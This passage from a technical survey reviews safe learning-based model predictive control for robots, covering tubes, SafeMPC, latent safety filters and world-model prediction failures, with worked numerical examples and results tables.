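Many controllers limit only the probability of violating a constraint at each step. At ten steps a second, a 5% limit allows an average of one violation every two seconds if the car always drives right at the tightened constraint.

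### Tubes and feedback

If the model's error always stays within a known bound, the planner does not need probabilities. For each planned state, it calculates a surrounding set that is guaranteed to contain the real state, and these sets together form a tube. The plan is safe if the whole tube satisfies the constraints.

Tubes can grow quickly because errors compound. If the one-step error is 0.01, as before, and the system stretches distances by a factor of 1.1 per step, the tube would rule out every plan longer than 25 steps in a corridor with 1 metre of free space on either side.

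This is too pessimistic, because the real controller measures the state at every step and corrects its course. An open-loop prediction leaves out these corrections. The planner can include them by planning a feedback rule along with the actions:

u(k) = v(k) + K(x(k) − z(k))

Here v(k) is the planned action, z(k) is the planned state and x(k) is the real one. The matrix K sets how strongly the controller reacts to a deviation. For a linear system x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k) with model error w(k), the deviation e(k) = x(k) − z(k) follows

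e(k+1) = (A + BK)e(k) + w(k)

Feedback can change the factor by which the system multiplies errors at each step, which better training cannot do. In the example, feedback with B = 1 and K = −0.6 reduces this factor from A = 1.1 to A + BK = 0.5. The deviation is then at most 0.01 after one step, 0.015 after two and 0.0175 after three, and it never reaches 0.02.

The corrections also need part of the action range, here up to 0.012, so the planner has to keep that amount in reserve.

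Tightening the constraints by the tube also preserves recursive feasibility. The planned state two steps ahead has a margin of 0.015. One step later, that state is only one step ahead and needs a margin of 0.01. The model error can have shifted it by at most 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, which equals the reduction in the required margin. Similarly, the terminal set's controller has to keep the system inside the set despite the model error.

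### Learning the cost but not the constraints

*Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) describes a planner that runs the same actions through two models. It uses a learned model to predict how well the plan will perform, and a simpler linear model with a tube to determine whether the plan is safe.

The real system is Ax + Bu + g(x, u), where g is the linear model's error. Aswani and colleagues assume that g stays inside a known bounded set W for all permitted states and actions. They also assume that sensors measure the whole state, though the engineer can enlarge W to include bounded measurement noise.

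Under these assumptions, if the planner has an admissible plan at the start, it has one at every later step and the system never violates a constraint. This holds with certainty for any learned model, however inaccurate, because the constraints do not depend on the model. Engineers can therefore use a neural network or any other regression method without proving anything about its accuracy.

The constraints use the linear model, even though the learned model is better, because the linear model's error has a smaller known bound. Suppose the linear model is wrong by at most 0.1, and the learned correction can also be as large as 0.1. If the correction has the wrong sign, the corrected prediction could be wrong by as much as 0.2. Without further knowledge of the learned model's accuracy, a guarantee based on it would need twice the margin.

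Aswani and colleagues also prove that, with these linear constraints, the optimal cost is continuous over the states from which an admissible plan exists, provided that the cost function and learned model are continuous. This matters because earlier examples showed that a tiny disturbance can destabilise MPC when the optimal cost jumps between neighbouring states. They also point out that finding a safe plan is a linear problem, even if finding the best one isn't.

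The drawback is that W never shrinks. If the recordings show that a car brakes better than the linear model predicts, the planner can use this to choose between admissible plans, but it still has to keep the original distance from the wall.

Aswani and colleagues tested the method on several real systems. On a quadrotor, it overshot less and settled faster than linear MPC, and it handled the disturbed air close to the ground. When they deliberately made the learning algorithm unstable so that it learned a wrong model, the controller still kept the quadrotor from crashing into the ground. The quadrotor also caught ping-pong balls that a person threw to it.

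In a single room, the controller reduced heating and cooling energy by up to 30% on warm days and 70% on cooler ones, compared with the existing thermostat control. A variant saved an average of 1.5 megawatt-hours a day in a seven-floor building. These results show that the learned model improves performance, but only the quadrotor experiment with the faulty model directly tests the separation between performance and safety.

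### Cautious MPC

*Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger, 2017) uses the learned model in the constraints as well. It adds a Gaussian process correction to a known model and approximates the predicted state at each step by a Gaussian. The planner tightens the constraints with the chance-constraint formula above. The margin is smaller where there are more recordings, so new data can make more plans admissible.

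On remote-controlled miniature racing cars, the controller performed better and was safer than one that used only the known model. The full-size racing car described earlier used the same type of correction.

The method assumes that the Gaussian process's variance is accurate and that a Gaussian describes the predicted state well. Even then, the chance constraints hold only approximately. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) objects that such methods generally enforce constraints only up to the horizon and don't account for their approximation errors.

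These errors can make the margin much too small. In the earlier example where the next state is the square of the current state, linearisation gives zero variance, so the planner would add no margin. For the cart whose three models gave different predictions, treating persistent errors as independent would cut the 95% margin after ten commands from 2.88 to 1.35 metres.

### Confidence regions that end in a safe set

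Koller and colleagues' SafeMPC bounds every approximation error in its predictions and requires each plan to end in a region known to be safe.

The system is again the sum of a known model and an unknown error g, with a Gaussian process trained on g. The earlier conference version, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, assumes that g is smooth in a specific sense. It must have a norm of at most B, where the norm measures how complex a function is relative to the Gaussian process's kernel. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following bound then holds:

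|μ(x, u) − g(x, u)| ≤ β·σ(x, u)

β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here μ and σ are the Gaussian process's mean and standard deviation, and λ describes the measurement noise. The number γ is the most information the recordings could provide about g, and it grows slowly as data accumulate.

The bound holds for all permitted states and actions at once, so the planner's search cannot weaken it.

SafeMPC extends the bound from one step to a whole plan as follows.

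1. Start from the measured state, a region of size zero.
2. Use a linear approximation of the known model to calculate where the region moves under the planned action and feedback.
3. Enlarge the result by βσ, evaluated at the region's centre. Add allowances for the known model's curvature and for how much g can vary within the region.
4. Enclose everything in an ellipsoid and repeat from step 2 for the next action.
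5. Allow the plan only if every ellipsoid satisfies the constraints and the last one lies entirely in the safe region.

With one state variable, a linear known model and no feedback, the region's radius r follows

r(k+1) = |A|·r(k) + βσ + L·r(k)

where L limits how quickly g can change with the state. If A = 1, βσ = 0.1 and L = 0.2, the radius is 0.1 after one step, 0.22 after two and 0.74 after five. Just adding up the five one-step errors would give 0.5. The difference comes from the allowance for g, which grows with the region.

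An ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q satisfies the constraint aᵀx ≤ b if

aᵀp + √(aᵀQa) ≤ b

This has the same form as the tightened chance constraint, but the ellipsoid now includes the approximation errors as well.

Once the system is inside the safe region, a backup controller can keep it there without ever violating a constraint. Koller and colleagues cannot prove that the planning problem will always have a solution. If it has none, SafeMPC follows the rest of the previous plan, which ends in the safe region, and then switches to the backup controller. If the system starts in the safe region, the probability that it ever violates a constraint is therefore at most δ, even when the solver finds no new plan.

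### What SafeMPC achieved in simulation

In both versions of the work, SafeMPC explored the dynamics of a simulated pendulum that falls over if it tilts too far. The planner searched for the state and action with the greatest uncertainty from which it could still return to the safe region. With a one-step horizon, it could barely leave that region. A four-step horizon gave the most informative data. With five steps, the ellipsoids grew so large that exploration slowed at first.

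Returning to safety usually takes fewer steps than completing a task. Koller and colleagues therefore plan two trajectories that share their first action. The shorter one uses ellipsoids to bound the possible states and leads back to the safe region, while the longer one uses ordinary Gaussian predictions to estimate the cost.

A safety filter, by contrast, changes an unsafe action without considering the task. Suppose a robot can move one position left, move one position right, or stay. The left position has the lowest cost but is forbidden, and the right position has the next lowest. A policy that ignores the constraint proposes moving left. The filter replaces this with the nearest safe action, which is to stay, so the robot never moves. If the robot plans both trajectories together, it can move right.

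Koller and colleagues then compared SafeMPC with cautious MPC on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole while moving to a target 0.4 metres from the end of its track. The return trajectory had two steps, and the length of the cost-estimating trajectory varied:

| Steps used to estimate cost | Failures, cautious MPC | Final cost, cautious MPC | Failures, SafeMPC | Final cost, SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
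| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

With 15 steps, SafeMPC never failed, and its average cost over successful runs was only 7% higher than cautious MPC's. With five steps, it was safe but did the task badly.

Each setting had six repetitions of eight runs. If the runs were independent, 48 without a failure would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The comparison also doesn't show how much the ellipsoids contributed, because cautious MPC had neither a safe region to end in nor a backup plan. Koller and colleagues attribute its failures with five steps to ignoring long-term consequences. With 15 steps, it seemed to fail because the solver often found no admissible plan and had no backup plan to use instead.

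### Can anyone know the error bound?

All these guarantees depend on a bound on the model error that the engineer has to supply. In the method of Aswani and colleagues, this bound is the set W. They note that W always exists if the error is continuous, and suggest estimating it from the errors left over after fitting the model. But the recordings may not contain the largest possible error.

They also simulated the compressor of a jet engine, where air flow can oscillate violently enough to cause damage. The controller settled faster than linear MPC and performed as well as nonlinear MPC, which used the true equations. But they calculated W from those equations, which an engineer with a real engine would not have, and added a small "subjectively-chosen" margin for numerical errors. An engineer who makes W very large to be certain may find that no terminal set exists.

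The smoothness bound B is just as hard to establish, because data can show that a chosen B is too small but not that it is large enough. Suppose a road has a narrow patch of ice between two places where a car has recorded its braking. The recordings are the same with or without the ice, but the function with the ice has a much larger norm. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that reliable error estimates are impossible without some assumption about g.

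In the experiments, β was set to 2 because the formula for it can be too conservative. With B = 1, λ = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 5%, the formula gives 2.5, and it never gives a value smaller than B. A value of 2 may still cover the real errors, since the formula is a worst case, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

The experiments also relied on knowledge of the true system. In the cart-pole test, the backup controller came from the true equations, and in the pendulum tests, the safe region was based on the true region in which the backup controller works. The simulations therefore show that the algorithm works when given a correct safe region, but not how to find one for an unknown robot.

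Koller and colleagues offer a second way to calculate the ellipsoids that uses a linear approximation of the Gaussian process's mean. Its assumptions are easier to check because it requires limits only for functions the engineer already has, not a limit on how fast the unknown g can change. However, their software calculates the size of each ellipsoid with a fixed number of iterations. They found the result accurate enough, but the proof assumes an exact value.

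### Noise without an upper limit

SafeMPC's proof also assumes that the system itself is not random. With Gaussian noise at every step, no finite tube contains the state with certainty, because deviations of any size are possible.

Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, replace the tube with a set that contains the deviation with a stated probability at each step. If feedback halves the deviation at each step and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the deviation's long-run standard deviation is 0.115 metres. A margin of 0.19 metres then keeps the car short of a wall with 95% probability.

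They use this margin to tighten the constraints in a predictive safety filter.

A large disturbance could push the car past the tightened constraint, and the planning problem would then have no solution if it started from the measured state. Wabersich and colleagues avoid this by starting each new plan from the previously planned state instead of the measured one. Disturbances do not affect the planned state, so the rest of the old plan, extended by one action that keeps the planned state in the terminal set, is always admissible.

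For example, if the planned position is 0.19 metres from the wall and a gust pushes the car 0.25 metres towards it, the car passes the limit by 0.06 metres. The planning problem still has a solution, and the feedback halves the deviation at the next step if there is no further disturbance, but the car has already violated the limit. The chance constraint permits such violations in 5% of cases, so recursive feasibility here doesn't mean that every step is safe.

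The filter still needs a bounded set for the model error, separate from the noise. For a linear system with unknown coefficients, Wabersich and colleagues calculate this set from the coefficients' posterior distribution. The result depends on choosing the right prior and noise model. Bounding the error also requires a limit on the state, because a coefficient error of 0.01 makes the prediction wrong by 0.1 when the state is 10 and by 10 when it is 1,000. They therefore assume that the error stays bounded outside a large region around the permitted states.

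### Softening the margin around another robot

A controller's uncertainty can also concern something it doesn't control. *Safe Learning Predictive Control for Ego-World Robotic Systems* (Valenti and Notarstefano, 2026) presents SOWL-MPC, a controller for an "ego" robot that has to learn the behaviour of a "world" robot sharing its surroundings.

The ego robot knows how the world robot's steering and throttle affect its motion, but not the policy the world robot uses to choose them. SOWL-MPC learns this policy with an approximate Gaussian process that remains fast as data arrive. A robot usually has fewer action variables than state variables, so there is less to learn than in a model of its whole motion. Training starts with prerecorded data and continues during driving.

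At each step, SOWL-MPC does the following:

1. It measures the position and motion of the world robot, with some noise, and updates the learned policy.
2. It uses the policy to predict the world robot's trajectory and approximates the uncertainty at each future step.
3. It plans the ego robot's trajectory with a safety distance that depends on this uncertainty.

If the world robot behaves unpredictably, there may be no plan that keeps the required distance. Valenti and Notarstefano therefore make the margin a soft constraint, so the planner can give up part of it but incurs a penalty for doing so.

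Suppose the ego robot needs a margin of 1.2 metres for 95% confidence but has only 1 metre. A hard constraint would leave the controller without a plan, whereas a soft one lets the robot continue with 1 metre. If the prediction is Gaussian, the collision probability at that step rises from 5% to about 8.5%. This is better than having no plan, but it exceeds the original 5% limit. The weight on the violation then determines how much risk the planner accepts, as with an uncertainty penalty.

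Valenti and Notarstefano tested SOWL-MPC in many randomised simulations with two small autonomous cars, then on real hardware in an indoor arena, where the robots repeatedly overtook each other and crossed paths. These tests show that a robot can learn another's policy and plan around it in real time, which SafeMPC's pendulum and cart-pole simulations did not test. But a proof like SafeMPC's would not hold for SOWL-MPC, because its predictions are approximate and its margin is softened.

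The learned policy also depends only on the world robot's own state. A human driver might slow down to let an overtaking car in or speed up to block it, but the model has no input for the overtaking car's position. The model can adapt only after observing the new behaviour, possibly in the middle of the manoeuvre. The planner may not be able to detect the change from the predicted variance either, because the world robot can act differently even in a familiar state.

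## Planning from images, where the safety constraint is also learned

SOWL-MPC can calculate the distance between its two robots because it measures both positions. A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets and observes it only through a camera has no comparable measurement for its constraint, which is that nothing may spill. Nobody can write that constraint as a formula over the pixels of an image or over the latent vector an encoder computes from them, so it has to be learned from examples. This adds a second source of error. The dynamics model may predict the wrong latent state, and the learned constraint may accept an unsafe one.

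### Learning when failure has become unavoidable

People can usually recognise a failure in an image even if they cannot define it. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a classifier ℓ(z) on the latent vectors of labelled images to be positive for safe states and negative for failures.

A classifier alone reacts too late. In one simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In a recorded failure, the robot had pushed the red blocks so far by step 14 that it could no longer keep them from falling, but the classifier flagged only step 28, when they had fallen.

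Nakamura and colleagues therefore also learn a value function V, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over u of V(z′)}

Here z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action u. Suppose ℓ is 0.8 for the bag's present state, a slow lift leads to a state with V = 0.5, and a sharp pull leads to one with V = −0.3. V for the present state is then min(0.8, 0.5) = 0.5. If every action led to a state with negative V, V would be negative now, even before anything had spilled.

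This is the reachability analysis described earlier, applied in latent space. Computing V on a grid is infeasible, since even the latent state for a simple driving task has 544 numbers. Instead, reinforcement learning uses rollouts of the world model to approximate V and a fallback policy that picks the safest action.

The resulting latent safety filter predicts one step ahead and allows the proposed action if V at the predicted state is above a small threshold. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over. A predictive safety filter finds an explicit backup trajectory at each step, whereas this filter relies on a network's estimate that one exists.

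### Blocks and a bag of Skittles

In the driving task, a simulated car moves at constant speed and has to steer around an obstacle. The true safe set is known, so the estimate can be checked against it. The filter, which used images and the car's heading, wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Its fallback policy crashed from 10 of 250 starting states that were safe in principle, compared with 4 for a policy trained on the true state.

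On the block task, the unfiltered policy knocked over a red block in 36% of 50 trials, and the filtered policy did so in 20%. Another filter, which estimates the risk of a violation, failed in 28%. With a stricter threshold, it still failed in 22% and left the task unfinished in another 70%.

Nakamura and colleagues then used a latent safety filter on a real Franka arm with an open bag of Skittles. They trained it on 1,300 recordings, mostly of random movements, with 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill. The filter overrode the person controlling the arm when they tried to pull the bag up sharply by its closed end, but did not intervene when they held it by its open end.

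The filter also improved a policy trained on demonstrations with a sealed bag, which never showed the consequences of a bad grip. It reduced the number of runs with a spill by 64%, and all but one of the remaining spills lost less than 5% of the bag's contents.

Even a perfectly computed V would assure safety only according to the learned world model and classifier. Gaps in their training data can make the filter too optimistic or too cautious. When the training data for the car contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

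### Treating uncertainty as a failure

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on recordings of a car that never entered one of the two forbidden regions. When the model simulated driving into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. A filter trained on such rollouts learns to classify driving into the region as safe.

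Their system, UNISafe, counts a transition as a failure if the model is too uncertain about it. An ensemble predicts the next latent state, and UNISafe measures its disagreement u by a difference in entropy, much like the exploration bonus of Kim and colleagues. The classifier's output is then replaced by

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where ε is the highest permitted disagreement and κ is a positive scaling factor. The rest of the method stays the same, so the value function now also covers states from which the robot cannot avoid an unfamiliar transition.

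The measure has to include the action, because the predicted state may look ordinary even when the prediction is wrong. In a test where the data contained no failures, UNISafe detected 95% of unsafe states, compared with 56% for a version that measured only how unusual the latent state was.

The method chooses the threshold ε by conformal prediction. For each held-out trajectory, it finds the level that all but a small share of the steps stay below. It then sets ε to a high quantile of those levels. This limits false alarms on trajectories like the training data, but not the number of dangerous transitions the filter misses, because there are no examples of unknown failures to calibrate on.

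Seo and colleagues compared filters on a simulated robot that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Failures | Ran out of time | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, using only the variance of the ensemble's means | 18% | 28% | 51% |

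UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the original filter, but most of the avoided failures became unfinished attempts, so the share of trials that ended in safe success rose only from 68% to 72%.

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. Fewer of the sequences toppled it with UNISafe than with the original filter. They do not claim a guarantee for the whole system, and they assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it or the camera's view.

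### SLS²: tubes in latent space

Neither filter calculates how far prediction errors could carry the robot from its plan. Nath and colleagues calculate this with SLS², which uses tubes and constraint tightening in a latent world model.

Computing tubes involves large matrices, so the latent state has to be small. The encoder compresses an image to 5 numbers for a two-jointed arm and 12 for a cube or a rope. The model's state s contains these numbers and their change since the previous image, which shows how fast things are moving. A small network predicts the next state, and training minimises its error over five-step rollouts.

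To learn the safety constraint, Nath and colleagues train a classifier c(z) on equal numbers of safe and violating images. They then use held-out violating images to raise its threshold from zero to η. Suppose there are 19 of these images, and the classifier correctly gives 16 of them a score of zero or less but scores the others 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. For a permitted error of 10%, conformal prediction sets η to the 18th-lowest score, 0.3. A state then counts as safe only if its score is at least 0.3.

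A second conformal bound covers the dynamics error at each step. A third calibration produces an ellipsoid that contains about 90% of the held-out latent states, and the planner must keep the whole tube inside it.

SLS stands for system level synthesis, a method that optimises the plan and its feedback together. The earlier tube used one fixed feedback matrix K, whereas SLS sets how much each possible error can affect every later state and action, and adds up these effects to get the tube. In the earlier example, the effects after three steps are 0.01, 0.005 and 0.0025, which add up to the same radius of 0.0175.

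The tightened constraint at step k is

c(z(k)) ≥ η + τ(k)

where τ(k) is the most that the tube could lower the score, according to a linear approximation of the classifier. With η = 0.3 and τ(k) = 0.2, the planned state needs a score of at least 0.5.

At every step, MPPI generates a rough plan, SLS² refines it subject to these constraints, and the robot carries out the first action. This takes 0.36 to 0.65 seconds.

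### What the theorem promises

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every real latent state and action over the plan's T steps lies in its tube. The proof uses the union bound to divide δ among the steps. If all the errors stay within their bounds, the feedback keeps the system in the tube.

The guarantee covers only one plan of five or ten steps, not safety over a whole task. Because there is no terminal set, finding an admissible plan now does not ensure that one will exist at the next step. The tube calculation also treats the learned dynamics as linear around the plan and, unlike SafeMPC, makes no allowance for curvature.

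For the rope task, the permitted failure probability was 0.4. Even if that applies to the whole plan, the theorem promises only 60%.

The theorem also doesn't cover the classifier, whose threshold has its own guarantee. At most a fraction δ of violating states pass the threshold, provided they resemble the calibration images. But the planner searches for states with high scores, and the threshold doesn't limit how often that search finds violating states that the classifier wrongly accepts. Any violating state in an admissible plan is one of these.

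### Does the planner break the premise?

The theorem assumes that each closed-loop error is exchangeable with the calibration errors, but a planner can violate this assumption through its choice of states. Suppose 1% of calibration transitions exceed the error bound, all when the gripper makes contact. If the planner's trajectories contain ten times as many contacts, 10% of steps exceed the bound. Over ten independent steps, the chance of at least one such error is then 65%, although the theorem bounds it at 10%.

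Nath and colleagues reply that their varied calibration runs resemble the situations that arise during planning. They add that the ellipsoid keeps the planner in regions where they have calibration data.

The ellipsoid excludes states far from the data, but the planner can concentrate on a region inside it where errors are large. The ellipsoid also limits only the states, so the planner can combine a familiar state with an unusual action. The similarity of the data is doubtful when the constraint itself changes the behaviour. On the cube task, for example, the arm tends to lift the cube because of how the model was trained, but the constraint forbids lifting it high.

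The calibration data also come from the same expert runs as the training data. The bound is valid only if the model was not trained on the calibration transitions, because training on them would make its errors on them unusually small. The method's description calls these transitions held out.

So the premise is plausible for mild constraints, but the ellipsoid does not show that it holds. Counting how often errors exceed their bounds while the planner is in control would test it directly.

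### Results on Reacher, Cube and Rope

Nath and colleagues tested SLS² on three simulated tasks. On Reacher, the arm must not fold its second link back too far. On Cube, the gripper must stay below 9 centimetres while it carries a cube. On Rope, two arms must move a rope over a bump. The simulator's own formulas labelled the training images, so these constraints could have been written down instead of learned. The classifier also had better labels than it would get on a real robot.

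Each task had 35 random combinations of start and goal, although some percentages for the planner without tubes fit 36 trials. In the table, the first number is the share of trials that violated the constraint, and the second is the share that violated it or missed the goal:

| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 0% / 0% | 6% / 6% | 0% / 11% |
| Without tubes | 0% / 3% | 69% / 72% | 31% / 39% |
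| Without tubes or ellipsoid | 0% / 3% | 75% / 78% | 22% / 31% |
| Latent safety filter | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 63% / 63% |
| Latent Policy Barrier | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 43% / 43% |
| No constraint | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 46% / 46% |

The tubes made a large difference on Cube and Rope and almost none on Reacher. They added little or no computing time. The ellipsoid alone had no clear effect, with two or three fewer violations on Cube and three more on Rope. Zero violations in 35 trials is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8%.

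The comparison with other methods is weaker evidence. Nath and colleagues implemented both of the other methods themselves, on their own latent model. They turned Latent Policy Barrier, which keeps a robot near known safe states, into a penalty in their planner's objective. The latent safety filter did no better than an unconstrained planner on Cube and worse on Rope, although it clearly reduced failures in its inventors' own tests. This difference could just as easily come from a poorly trained value function as from a flaw in the method.

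They also tested the parts of the system on Reacher without a constraint, over 200 trials:

| Version | Failures | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, gradient-based planner | 16.5% | 0.43 s |
| Trained on single steps | 75.5% | 0.58 s |
| Two past images instead of the latent change | 99% | 0.07 s |
| CEM instead of the gradient-based planner | 43% | 0.07 s |

Training on rollouts and representing motion explicitly were both essential. Gradient-based planning outperformed CEM, whereas Agrawal and colleagues found the opposite with DINO-WM. Nath and colleagues attribute the advantage of gradient-based planning to latent dynamics that are nearly linear over short distances, though CEM also ran for less than a sixth as long.

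They tested the planner on real hardware only without constraints. Two robot arms moved a rope to match a goal image, with no obstacle to avoid.

### Putting the learned constraint into the search

SLS² requires every plan to satisfy the constraint, but many planners use the constraint only to rank sampled plans. Constrained CEM ranks action sequences with no predicted violation first and orders the rest by how badly they violate the constraint. SafeDreamer (Huang et al., 2024) combines this search with Lagrangian penalties, whose weights adapt to the violations. It applies both in a world model that continues to learn from interaction.

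Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, points out that neither the penalty nor the sampling guarantees a safe plan. A penalty lets the planner trade safety against the rest of the objective, and no finite number of samples is certain to include a safe sequence. If one sequence in 1,000 is safe, 500 random samples will include no safe sequence 61% of the time.

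Younger instead uses the constraint to direct the search. A network estimates the distance to the nearest hazard, and a control barrier function limits how fast the robot may use up its margin. The planner then works as follows:

1. Start from a plan found by a small MPPI search, or from the previous plan if that is better.
2. Replace the learned dynamics and constraint with linear approximations around this plan.
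3. Solve the resulting convex problem, with slack variables so that it always has a solution and a penalty on large changes.
4. Roll out the new plan in the full model, and accept it if it achieves at least a quarter of the predicted improvement.
5. Repeat until the plan stops changing, up to 40 times.

The networks have smooth activations and limited weights, which bounds the error of the linear approximations. If the search converges with zero slack, the plan satisfies the constraint in the model, and no small change would improve it to first order. If it converges with nonzero slack, there is probably no admissible plan nearby. When a sampling planner finds no safe sequence, it is unclear whether none exists or the planner drew too few samples.

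This certificate applies only to the learned model. The method also assumes that the recordings include violations, that each observation determines the state, and that the sensors measure the distance to hazards. The tests used simulated distance sensors rather than images, so they don't show whether the method works when the constraint is learned from camera images.

In the main comparison, over 240 episodes on two navigation tasks, 21% of the planner's episodes ended in a violation, compared with 25% each for MPPI and CEM with the same computing time. The difference was not significant, and it was close to zero across all the models tested with the same horizon. Without the MPPI start, the planner's violation rate was 58%. The clearer benefit came at longer horizons, where the planner earned more total reward than MPPI and CEM, although each horizon used a different world model. Violations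 at those horizons were too rare to compare the planners' safety.

The learned constraint was more useful as a warning. A violation followed within the horizon on 0.04% of steps when the plan satisfied the constraint with some margin, and on 3% when it did not. For every planner, at least 93% of violations came after a plan that lacked this margin. Younger's planner has no backup controller for such plans, so the robot carries them out anyway.

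## Failures that uncertainty estimates do not reveal

In Younger's tests, the planner's output gave a warning before nearly all violations. But some plans fail without warning, even though they satisfy every constraint in the model and have little predicted uncertainty. In other cases, the uncertainty estimate is sound, but the machine's response to it causes the harm.

### Mistakes that all the models share

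An ensemble's disagreement measures only the errors that differ between its members. Suppose five networks all predict that a cart will move 1 metre, give or take a centimetre, and it moves half a metre. Their predictions differ by about 1 centimetre, but they are wrong by about 50 centimetres. Adding more networks averages out their individual errors but doesn't change the error they share.

When the networks in an ensemble make the same error, the cause is often their shared data. If the data for a PETS ensemble contain a single missed grasp, there is an 89% chance that some of its five networks train on it while others don't, which can make their predictions about risky grasps differ. If the data contain no missed grasp, all five networks train only on successes and will probably predict that the next grasp succeeds too.

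*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen et al., 2026) tested how well video world models predict such misses. These models generate the camera images that a sequence of robot actions should produce. Each model received the first image of a real episode and the recorded actions, and generated the remaining images. The tasks were picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. About 40% of the attempts in the human-operated episodes failed. In one example, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the generated video shows a successful grasp.

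A vision-language model then checked the generated images against statements about the real outcome, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper". The table gives the average share of statements that were false in the generated images for one robot, the AgiBot G2. In the last column, a trained policy chose the recorded actions.

| Model | First 30 seconds | Whole episode (about 2 minutes) | Actions from a policy |
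|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 27% | 40% | 43% |
| IRASim | 44% | 58% | 38% |
| DreamDojo | 47% | 62% | 56% |
| Cosmos 3 | 47% | 67% | 66% |
| Ctrl-World | 49% | 62% | 73% |

All seven models in the study, including two tested only on human hands, predicted the movement of the arm or hand better than the movement of the objects. Cosmos 3 had a misalignment of 11 for the robot's arm and 55 for the object, on a scale where 0 is perfect. The round-trip check on a plan's actions would therefore miss many of the errors in predicting objects.

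WorldOracle tests single models, so it doesn't measure how much the members of an ensemble would disagree. Its scores also weight false failures and false successes equally. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the direction of the error. They altered successful demonstrations, for example by weakening the grip or letting go of the object early, and ran the altered versions in a simulator. For 79% of the 484 sequences that failed, a released model predicted a value above 0.5, the threshold for success. It distinguished failures from successes no better than chance.

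Xu and colleagues explain that if the training data show only one action from each starting scene, a model can predict the outcome from the scene and ignore the action. Every member of an ensemble can learn this shortcut. Xu and colleagues found weak sensitivity to actions in four released models from two architecture families, so combining different architectures would probably not remove the problem.

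Their remedy, CureWM, fine-tunes the model on the altered sequences, both failed and successful. This cut the 79% to 30% in the main test and to an average of 38% over four training runs. The model's ability to tell failures from successes rose from 0.50 to 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but false alarms on successful sequences rose from 31% to 38%. In a test with a real arm picking up a cup, a model trained only on successes predicted what looked like success for failing actions in 27 of 30 cases. Two CureWM models did so in 10 and 12 of 30.

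With the same number of failures per task, altered demonstrations widened the gap between the values of successful and failing actions far more than a policy's ordinary failed attempts did (0.124 against 0.014). However, somebody has to carry out the failing actions, and the model learns mainly about the kinds of failure that the alterations produce. When Xu and colleagues left one kind out of the training data, the improvement carried over to that kind unevenly.

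A low rate of false successes can also be misleading. On another set of tasks, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it rated 99% of successes as failures.

### Conditions that the model leaves out

Suppose a model is trained on thousands of recordings of a car braking at 5 m/s² on a dry road, and its state variables are the car's position and speed but not the road surface. On ice the car brakes at 2.5 m/s², so stopping from 10 m/s takes 20 metres instead of 10. The model's uncertainty stays low because the recordings include similar positions and speeds.

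Other people and machines cause a similar problem when they react to the controlled system. A model trained on traffic recordings may predict that the car behind will keep its speed, because cars usually do. But if the controlled car moves into the gap ahead of that car, the driver behind may accelerate to close it. The recordings can cover every position and speed involved and still contain no reaction to this manoeuvre.

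*Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on four simulated tasks that changed mid-run, without retraining the models. The target drifted in PushT and jumped in Reacher and Cube, and the doorway in TwoRoom slid back and forth. The paper's proposed planner, also called Fast-JEPA, failed in 3.5% of trials on the original tasks and 26% on the changed ones.

Part of this increase comes from stricter rules that required the agent to stay at the goal at the end or reach two targets in succession. Of the four changes, only the moving doorway alters the surroundings rather than the goal. With the moving doorway, Fast-JEPA's failure rate rose from 0.3% to 15%. The failure rate of INTACT, the next best planner overall on the changed tasks, rose from 1% to 55%.

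One remedy is to compare each prediction with the next measurement. If the model's error should exceed a bound only 1% of the time, and errors are independent, three such errors in a row have a one-in-a-million chance. Real errors tend to persist, so false alarms are more common than this, but a run of large errors is still good evidence that something has changed.

Latent world models usually stay frozen during use, which can make planning fail when conditions change (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026). *AdaJEPA*, the paper that makes this point, proposes a latent world model that adapts while MPC is running.

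An update can only use what the system has already observed. If the car first brakes 12 metres from the wall but needs 20 metres to stop on the ice, it detects the ice too late to avoid hitting the wall. Testing the brakes gently earlier would have supplied the same information in time.

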